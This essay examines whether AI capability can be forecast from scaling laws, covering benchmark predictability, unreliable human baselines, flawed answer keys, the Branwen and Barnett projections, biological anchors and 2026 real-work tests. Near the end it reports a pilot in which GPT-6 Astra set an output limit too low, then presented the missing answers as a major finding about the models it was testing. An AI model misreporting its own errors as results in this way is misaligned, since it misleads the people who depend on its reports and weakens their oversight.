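Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether benchmark scores can be predicted from scale. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were noisy. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on 12 benchmarks with an average error of 2.0 points.

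They were asking different questions. Lourie and colleagues looked for tasks whose scores form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss:

y = a e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score and x is the loss. A task whose scores follow an S-curve fails this test even if an S-curve would predict them well. Therefore, 39% is too low an estimate of the share of tasks that some method could predict.

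Krajewski and colleagues tested prediction under favourable conditions. They trained 130 models themselves, with up to 17 billion parameters, using one design and, for the main test, 20 tokens per parameter. They chose popular benchmarks and fitted the curve only to scores at least five points above chance. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit. Even so, the error on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, was 5.6 points. Models trained on general web text alone stayed near chance on mathematics and programming, so the curves apply only to the mix of text that produced them.

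Small differences in set-up can change how performance varies with loss. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in another study with similar training text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction as loss fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance showed no trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a clearer trend in the study with a wider range.

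Models in a mixed collection differ in training text, design and tuning as well as scale. Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by fitting an S-curve to the best scores at each level of compute. The curve mostly held up against newer models, but that test counts how many models fall on each side of the curve, so a curve could pass and still be far off for a particular model.

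Even within one family, every model needs careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that among models of 4 to 34 million parameters, no scaling law for loss was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, but an accurate one emerged with 256.

Averaging over tasks also helps prediction, because jumps that happen at different scales partly cancel out, and so does the noise in each task. The resulting curve is smoother, but it can't show which abilities a larger model will have.

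#### Doing without a formula

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicts scores with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network learned from thousands of records of how scores change during training. It takes the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss.

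Errors of this size can be less impressive than they look, because the scores may vary little. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve and 2.0 for the neural network. The S-curve and the broken power law both had errors about four times higher on unfamiliar model families, including one with a different architecture, than on new runs of familiar models.

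### How far ahead the tests reach

A prediction made 20% of the way through a training run extends to five times the compute used so far. Other successful tests extrapolate over similar ranges. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted curves to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then trained another model with eight times the largest fitted compute. Its loss and average benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves. In the "far extrapolation" test in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the held-out models had 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of those in the fit.

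Finnveden projected results that would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and more likely 100,000 to 1,000,000 times. Accurate predictions at five or ten times the compute are weak support for that projection, since all four curves in the invented example would have passed a test at that distance. Errors in the slope also grow with distance. If a forecaster overestimates the gain from each tenfold increase in compute by two points, the prediction is two points too high after one increase and ten points too high after five.

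A few predictions have extrapolated further. Caballero and colleagues report accurate predictions at more than 100,000 times the scale of the largest data point used in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with 1,000 times less compute, although performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale. Long extrapolations can therefore work, but a forecaster still has to know beforehand which tasks will improve predictably.

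van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with the case in which small models score almost nothing. They make each question easier by degrees and study how scores depend on both scale and help. In their most accurate version, a stronger model that can see the solution helps to choose each token, with an adjustable weight H. At H = 0 the tested model works alone. They fit one S-curve to all the results:

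score = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The lower limit sets a minimum score, so the curve can stay flat before it rises. Even when small models fail every question alone, their scores with help can show how quickly performance improves with scale. Setting H, the amount of help, to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model working alone.

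They tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, a family of openly available models trained in a consistent way. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times more, to within three points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. For other model families, they used simpler hints that reveal part of a worked solution. For example, an S-curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was three points off.

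The accuracy of the predictions on Delphi depended on training several models at most sizes, each from a different random starting point. The average error across nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points with these repeats and 10.2 without them. Brown and colleagues published scores for only one model of each size.

The thousandfold test also covered the lower part of the curve, because the largest Delphi model scored only 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed they could predict when scores would start to rise. Projecting when AI will reach human level on most benchmarks requires predicting how the rise slows near the top, where the candidate curves differ most.

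## Is human level a fixed line?

The fourth premise is that human performance on a benchmark is a single number that doesn't change as models improve. But that number depends on who took the test, how researchers combined their answers and whether the answer key was right.

The measured human level can also change quickly. In 2016, one research team found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a set of recorded phone calls. In 2017, another team measured 5.1%. The second team's speech recogniser had an error rate of 5.5%, which was better than the 2016 human figure but worse than the 2017 one.

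### Where four human baselines came from

| Benchmark | Human score | Who the people were | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Crowd workers and volunteers from several studies | Mostly majority votes, averaged over eight tasks |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | Crowd workers | Accuracy on questions that people had already screened |
| MMLU | 34.5% | Crowd workers | Accuracy of people without special training |
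| MMLU | 89.8% | Nobody | An estimate from exam results |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.7% | Expert raters | Average rater |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 94.4% | Expert raters | Best rater on each task |

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the human scores for four of the eight tasks from earlier studies. For the other four, they hired Mechanical Turk workers at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers first practised on up to 30 examples and checked their answers against the key. Five workers then answered each test question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

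A majority vote is more accurate than a single person. If each worker is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Real workers' mistakes overlap, so the gain is smaller. The human score of 80% on Word in Context, by contrast, is the average of four people working alone, so the 89.8 combines group scores with individual ones.

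The human baseline is imprecise. On BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, crowd workers answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions and scored 89%, with a standard error of about three points. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the overall human score on SuperGLUE by 0.1 points, 89.9 to 89.8, and the company announced that it had surpassed human performance. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, though Microsoft had trained it further on each task.

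HellaSwag's high human score is partly due to how Zellers and colleagues built the test in 2019. They used a model to pick wrong endings that fooled other models, asked people to check the results, and kept the passages on which people agreed most. This tended to remove questions that people found confusing, so people were bound to do well on the rest.

Neither MMLU figure is a good measure of a typical person or a typical expert. The crowd workers had no particular reason to know professional law or college chemistry, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how many workers there were, what they were paid or how long they had. The expert figure combines top scores from each field, such as the 95th percentile on the medical licensing questions, which was about 87%. No single person is at that level in all 57 subjects. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first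 model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%. It reached that score by sampling 32 chains of reasoning per question. With the usual method of five solved examples and a single answer, it scored 83.7%.

The BIG-Bench raters, unlike the models, could use any resource, including internet searches. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) then selected the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard because no earlier model had beaten the average rater on them. The best-rater score is also partly luck. If five raters, all with a true accuracy of 70%, each answer 30 questions, the best of them will score about 80% on average.

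GPQA, a graduate-level science test, has unusually well-documented human baselines, but they don't set a single human level. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Experts scored 81% on the Diamond subset, but questions were generally included in it only if experts had answered them correctly. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored 70% on the same subset.

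Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that most were neither rigorous enough nor well documented enough to support claims about people and models. They ask researchers to give people and models the same questions and to report recruitment, pay, instructions, tools and uncertainty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes similar recommendations.

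Even a careful team may now struggle to measure how well people perform without AI help. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated that 33 to 46% of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. A new human baseline measured with such workers would rise as models improve.

### Wrong answer keys

A person who knows every answer still loses marks when the answer key is wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024) had 14 annotators check MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or a question too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had an error, including one whose key said that the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

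A perfect solver that got every flawed question wrong would score 93.5%. If it did as well as chance on them, getting one in four right, it would score 95.1%. A model can score higher than that only by reproducing the errors, for instance because its training text included the questions and their answer key.

The errors affect the human line too, but nobody applied them to the expert estimate, since those scores come from real exams with their own keys. Suppose experts get 89.8% of the sound questions right and do no better than chance on the flawed ones. Their score on MMLU as published would be

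0.9351 × 89.8 + 0.0649 × 25 = 85.6%

A few thousand proofreading decisions lower the human-level line from 89.8% to 85.6%. On the invented benchmark from earlier, where each tenfold increase in model size added about ten points, that change cuts the projected size by a factor of 2.6 with the straight-line projection and 9.3 with the S-curve.

Error rates depend on what counts as an error. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reported in 2022 that 36% of the HellaSwag questions it examined had errors. Many had bad grammar or nonsensical endings, which don't necessarily change the answer. People could hardly have scored 95.6% on the benchmark if all the flawed questions had wrong answer keys.

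### From the average person to the expert

Choosing a different group of people matters much more. Taking the two human scores from BIG-Bench Hard and reading them off the curves in the invented example gives:

| Human line | Score | Size, straight line | Size, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 67.7% | 5.9 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^11 |
| Best rater | 94.4% | 2.8 × 10^14 | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| Increase | | 470× | 140,000× |

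The two curves agree to within about 15% for the average rater but differ by a factor of more than 300 for the best rater.

Real scores give a similar spread. GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 26.0% and 43.9% on MMLU. The data above chance allow only a straight line through those two points. With parameters on a log scale, that line reaches the crowd workers' 34.5% at 45 billion parameters and the estimated experts' 89.8% at about 140 trillion. Reaching "human level on MMLU" could therefore take a model smaller than GPT-3 or one about 800 times larger.

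Human level in mathematics also depends on who is tested. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark of competition problems in 2021, they gave a few people an hour to solve 20 of the problems. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

A forecaster can deal with this by naming the human comparison group in advance and projecting a model size for each human-level line. Choosing the line after seeing the scores does not work.

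### An extrapolated line for text prediction

Nobody had a good measurement of how well people predict text, even though text prediction seems like the ideal test for a projection from model size. Language models are trained on this task, and the scaling laws directly describe their performance on it.

Forecasters took human level to be a perplexity of 12 per word. The figure comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017), which had people rate sentences rather than predict words. Shen and colleagues took the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences and had 24 language models finish each one, always choosing the most probable next word. Then 288 crowd workers rated the results, mixed with the original sentences, from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score was the number of its sentences rated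 3 divided by the number rated 0.

The original sentences scored 7.95. The best model, a recurrent network with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores against the logarithm of perplexity and extended it to 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12. They concluded that human performance was 10 to 20 years of research away.

The curve fitted well, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.95, but it had to cover about one and a half times the range of the data, and scores were erratic among the models nearest the target. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a worse perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91. A cubic can also bend sharply outside the range it was fitted to.

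Shen and colleagues found support in Shannon's 1951 estimates. At 5.5 letters per word, 0.648 bits per letter gives a perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or 11.8. But 0.648 bits is near the bottom of Shannon's range, and his upper figure of 1.3 bits gives a perplexity of 142, so the agreement with 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The word-prediction target of Hestness and colleagues, 2.48 nats, also corresponds to a perplexity of 12.

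The perplexity of 12 is an estimate of how good a model must be for its sentences to pass as human, not of how well people predict text. Models passed as human sooner than the forecast of 10 to 20 years. Brown and colleagues found in 2020 that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank was then 20.5. The texts and tests differ, but a model evidently did not need a perplexity as low as 12 to fool most readers.

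### Branwen's 2.2 million

In 2020, in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen projected how much compute a GPT-style model would need to predict text as well as people do.

Branwen first needed a human score to compare with GPT-3's. The human score of 12 came from a dataset on which GPT-3 had no result, and he found no human scores for web text or the Penn Treebank. That left LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had put human perplexity at between 1 and 2, without giving a source. His best guess was that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person.

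He then carried that ratio over to web text, where Brown and colleagues had fitted the loss of the GPT-3 models as

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, one of which is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. Half of that is about 0.86. Setting L to 0.86 and solving for C gives

C = (2.57 / 0.86)^(1/0.048) = 2.99^20.8 ≈ 8.0 × 10^9

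Dividing by 3,640 gives 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. (Halving the loss exactly would take 1.9 million times. Rounding to 0.86 accounts for the rest.)

Branwen used two trends to convert this into dates. If the compute of the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, 22 doublings would take a little over six years and end in 2027. Such a model would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and if the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to $1 billion by 2038. He himself called the extrapolation irresponsible and said the compute trend would have to break.

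The exponent makes the answer depend almost entirely on the guess about people. Since compute grows as the 20.8th power of the ratio between GPT-3's loss and the human loss, OpenAI's unsourced range for LAMBADA covers nearly every possible conclusion. With GPT-3 at 1.92:

| Human perplexity on LAMBADA | Human loss (nats) | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | Already passed |
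| 1.5 | 0.41 | 20,000× |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 1 million× |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 340 billion× |
| 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Finnveden objected that the calculation used the gap between GPT-3 and people on LAMBADA but assumed that this gap would close as slowly as loss on general text was falling, even though GPT-3's loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster. The calculation also left out the slowdown expected where the compute law and the data law cross. He suggested that, at the rate of progress so far, models might match crowd workers on the benchmarks closest to word prediction at about 10^27 FLOP.

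The formula Branwen used has no floor on loss, while the refitted Chinchilla formula puts the floor at 1.82 nats and GPT-3's loss at 2.01. If those figures are anywhere near right, even a perfect predictor's loss would be only about 10% lower than GPT-3's, so people's loss could not be half of GPT-3's, as Branwen's projection assumes. The floor is an extrapolation and depends on the text, but it would have to be very wrong for that assumption to hold.

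### Barnett's dates

In 2021, Matthew Barnett extrapolated benchmark records over time instead of over compute. He fitted straight lines to the best published results on several text-prediction benchmarks and calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower estimate for English. The mean date was 23 December 2024 and the median was June 2022. One benchmark, the character version of the Penn Treebank, gave 2034. Moving the target anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits shifted the dates by a few years at most.

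Shannon's lower estimate is meant to describe the text itself, and therefore the limit for any predictor. Barnett noted that a model at this limit would be superhuman, so he was using a threshold that no person could be expected to reach.

Chinchilla's 0.66 bits per byte on Wikipedia, reported in 2023, came close to the forecast's target a year before the mean predicted date. But Wikipedia was an unusually easy test for Chinchilla, and many other datasets could have been used to check the forecast. A straight-line projection must also fail eventually, because it falls below zero bits per byte, which is impossible.

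### Testing people directly

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the same task as the models. Sixty participants, mostly from an AI safety laboratory and a Facebook group, earned $30 an hour to read web pages one token at a time and guess the next. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did better than every participant.

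Practice did not help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32%. Having to guess tokens may have been a handicap, since people don't think in fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably, though this also removed many of the rare names that models predict better than people do.

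An earlier study without the token problem found a similar result. Fifty people predicted the words of a podcast, and their pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Guessing the single likeliest token is still not what a model trains to do. A model gives a probability to each of some 50,000 tokens, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities. For a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had produced, and asked how likely each was. The answers give ratios. If r(x, y) is how many times likelier a person finds token x than the real token y, the person's probability for y is

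h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

with the sum running over every token x, including y itself. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so sampling those is enough for a rough estimate.

People did worse than that small GPT-2 model here as well. This result is less reliable than the first because participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to follow, and poor calibration worsens a person's score however well they read. The sampling also tends to underestimate perplexity, which makes both people and models look better than they are.

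A model that writes worse than people can still predict text better, because predicting well means spreading probability sensibly over all the good continuations, while writing a sensible sentence takes only one. Prediction also benefits from knowing obscure names, website boilerplate and an author's favourite words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models' better predictions may reflect how much general knowledge they can store, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

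So a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters exceeded human level on this task. Branwen had estimated that reaching human level would take more than two million times GPT-3's compute.

### The line and the largest models of 2026

Nobody has come close to the compute that Branwen's estimate called for. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations. The run used more than 100,000 chips and was OpenAI's largest, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The largest earlier run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

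Astra's compute is about 3,200 times GPT-3's. That is average growth of 3.6-fold a year, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than elevenfold a year. Branwen's figure of 7 × 10^29 FLOP is still about 700 times Astra's compute, and exceeds even what a national crash programme could buy. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* estimates that spending $244 billion a year for three years, which would match the Apollo programme's peak share of the American economy, would pay for a run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

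Meanwhile, models had been passing human baselines with far less:

| Human line | A model above it | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People guessing the next token | GPT-Neo-125M | 2 × 10^20 | 0.0007× |
| Crowd workers on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1× |
| Average rater on BIG-Bench Hard | Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Estimated experts on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 160× |
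| Branwen's line for text prediction | None | 7 × 10^29 | 2,200,000× |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra does this with about 0.14% of the compute needed, on Branwen's line, to predict web text as well as a person. Better training methods and written reasoning account for part of that difference. But they are not needed to explain why the line was wrong about text prediction, because small models of GPT-3's kind had already overtaken people at it before anyone measured how well people did.

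## Does a human-level score mean human-level ability?

The fifth premise is that a model with a human-level score has the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. If this premise is false, a projection can still estimate the model size needed for a given score, but it is little help in predicting what such a model could do outside the benchmark.

### One model, many tests

The premise is most convincing when one model does well on many different tests after seeing only a few examples of each. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden took such a model seriously because it has little chance to learn a dataset's quirks and could probably do many tasks that nobody tested. He argued that if it can do enough such tasks, how it does them no longer matters. He also found GPT-3's writing more impressive than its scores, the opposite of what he would expect from a model that solved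 the tests in some narrow way.

Tricks usually work on only one dataset. A model that has learned that the right answers in one test tend to be longer can't use this in arithmetic or translation, so it would need a separate trick for each test. But GPT-3 could draw tricks from its training text as well as from the prompt, by using any regularity that the text shared with the test questions.

### Why scores can overstate ability

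Models have reached near-human scores before by using hidden patterns in the test questions. In 2019, Niven and Kao studied a test in which a model has to pick which of two assumptions makes an argument work. Google's language model BERT got 77% right, three points less than people without training. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the right option than in the wrong one. When Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each question, so that these words no longer helped identify the answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

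Ambiguous questions can also hide a gap between model and human ability. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. A model that picks any plausible answer to such a question will match the answer key about as often as a person does, so similar scores on these questions don't show that their abilities are similar.

Test questions can also leak into the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left many in, and retraining would have cost too much. When they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that didn't overlap with that text, most results barely changed, though its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, fell by about three points. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models scored up to eight points lower on them than on the originals,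 while the leading models scored about the same on both.

Leakage is a particular problem for projections from size, because larger models memorise more. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo models with the beginnings of passages from their training data. With each tenfold increase in size, the share of passages the models could continue word for word rose by 19 percentage points. Leaked questions can therefore raise larger models' scores more than smaller models', which makes the curve of scores against size steeper.

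Designers also choose tests that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models, since a test that every model passes or fails can't be used to compare them. In 2018, BERT scored 86% on SWAG, a test of choosing how a scene continues, within months of the test's release, while people scored 88%. On HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, BERT scored 47%, about half the human score. A forecaster would have put human level just beyond BERT using SWAG, but much further away using HellaSwag.

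Finnveden thought this selection could mislead in either direction. Designers keep finding harder questions, so a model that beats today's version of a test may still be below human level. But after years of filtering, a test may consist mostly of odd cases that rarely come up in real work, and models could fail it long after they become useful.

Some skills are missing from benchmarks because they are hard to score. A journalist, for example, has to decide what is worth reporting, which sources to trust and how to treat what they say in confidence. These judgments are much harder to score than the accuracy of a model's summary of an article.

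### From brains to parameters

Some forecasters estimate how large a network with general ability would have to be, without using test scores. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) did this for a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She put the human brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than the brain. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. To keep pace with a person, a model would have to process roughly 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settled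 on a ratio of about 30:

10^16 / 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

The 80% interval runs from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so its top is more than three million times its bottom. GPT-3 is only slightly below the bottom. Finnveden noted that his benchmark curves approached the maximum near her median, and he took this as some evidence for the median.

The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If a synapse is like a parameter, Cotra's central figure roughly matches that number. The match supports her figure less than it seems to, because estimates of the brain's computation often start from the number of synapses and how often they fire.

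People also learn from far less text per synapse than models do per parameter. Vegesna and colleagues count about 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens for a person, or one token for every 500,000 synapses. The Chinchilla rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter, which is ten million times the human ratio. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might therefore not learn the way the brain does.

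The choice of which biological quantity to match is also a guess. Cotra also considered a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2. She doubted that researchers could design one soon. Another of her hypotheses was based on the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, about 10^24 FLOP, rather than on model size. Her median for this hypothesis was a thousand times higher, about 10^27 FLOP, which is close to the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. She was sceptical of it, partly because it implied that companies could already have afforded to build a transformative model. Matching all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution gave a median of about 10^41 FLOP.

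### Why the Chinchilla correction moved the estimates apart

To get from a network's size to its training compute, Cotra used

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α

F is the model's computation per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K P^α is the number of data points it needs. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. For predicting text, H is the time a person takes to read one token, but for long-term planning it could be years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The median compute ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H.

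In Finnveden's replica of this model, a network with a trillion parameters needed about 1.6 × 10^11 data points, and the number grew as the 0.8th power of size. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 1.5 × 10^13. In the comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden (2022) switched to the Chinchilla recommendation of 2.12 × 10^13 data points for a trillion parameters, growing in proportion to size. That gives 6.4 × 10^15 data points for the larger network, about 420 times as many, and raises the training compute by the same factor. When he ran the replica with its full ranges, the median rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

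The correction raised compute estimates based on brain size but lowered those based on benchmarks. Starting from the brain fixes the number of parameters, and under the correction a network of that size needs much more training text. When forecasters start from a benchmark, they fix the score, and therefore roughly the loss, and look for the least compute that reaches it. The correction showed that a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss with less compute. Finnveden's equations gave a certain loss at 100,000 times GPT-3's compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, reaching that loss takes only about 30% as much compute.

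Another commenter overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper and read off a much bigger saving, from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. Finnveden objected that those graphs omitted the faster growth in data he had already allowed for. Even with the smaller saving, the same correction moved the two approaches about three orders of magnitude apart.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use loss, rather than exams or brains, to estimate how much compute a model would need before an expert could not tell its output from a person's. Their method doesn't need a human score for predicting text, so it avoids the problem that small models already do this better than people.

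The part of a model's loss above the Chinchilla formula's floor, L − E, comes from the differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge would gain about whether a person or the model wrote a text. For a judge who starts undecided and stops when 90% sure, the average length of text needed is about

k = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

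The judge has collected an average of 1.76 nats of evidence when they stop. The slowdown s is how many times more text a real judge needs than an ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's k-performance. If a grandmaster needed an average of 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program would pass in almost any single game, since nearly all games are shorter.

The main assumption is that a model experts can't distinguish from people is at least as competent as those people. A competent model may still be easy to distinguish from people, as when a program plays excellent Go in an obviously inhuman style. Imitating people is therefore only one way to match their ability. Other ways may take less compute, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the compute needed for imitation as an upper bound on the compute needed to match human ability.

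Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Epoch AI polled its staff, whose median answer was 53. With that value, the two sets of Chinchilla constants give:

| Text the judge needs | L − E (nats) | Compute, published constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.093 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 5,600 tokens (a scientific paper) | 0.017 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
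| 100,000 tokens (a book) | 0.0009 | 3 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^36 |

Correcting the constants cuts the compute by a factor of about 120 for a scientific paper and more than a thousand for a book. The choice of text matters even more, and Barnett and Besiroglu thought the right k might be the largest uncertainty. They suggested testing the method on games such as chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to reach human level.

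The assumption also depends on how thorough the judge is. A paper with invented results might fool someone who only reads it, so Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time. But such a judge would need less text to spot the model, which would make the slowdown smaller and the estimated compute higher.

Epoch AI combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It first lowered the compute estimates because they were upper bounds. The median forecast was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as an illustration of what current trends imply, not as its researchers' overall views.

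### Exam scores and paid work in 2026

Models now score near the top of the older tests. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's new models scored 94% on GPQA Diamond in June 2026, above the experts' scores. Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to help compare models. A score of 94% on 198 questions leaves about 12 wrong answers, so a few faulty questions can affect scores as much as a real difference between two models.

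Flawed benchmarks are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight more benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to assess the other four.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, was meant to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise is because Phan and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer at the time, which kept the first scores low, and because Fable 5.2 could use tools. Even so, Fable 5.2 correctly answered most of a set of questions chosen because earlier models failed them. This is good evidence of progress on hard questions with known answers, but the benchmark doesn't test the ability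 to work out what the question is, which jobs also require.

Epoch AI has tested this more directly by giving models its own work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three of his tasks that called for planning, creativity and taste, and the AI agents failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on a larger set of tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the work on the points they would check in an employee's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these points on average.

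Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the points does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met mostly the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models it was testing. The write-up alone could have misled an employee, so someone still had to check the work.

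In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

The failure on every task looks worse than it is, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That left only tasks that models still fail. Second, a model must meet every requirement to complete a task. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it would complete 82% of tasks. Real errors are not independent, but completed tasks can still stay rare while models improve steadily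 on individual requirements, for the same reason that exact-answer scores jump.

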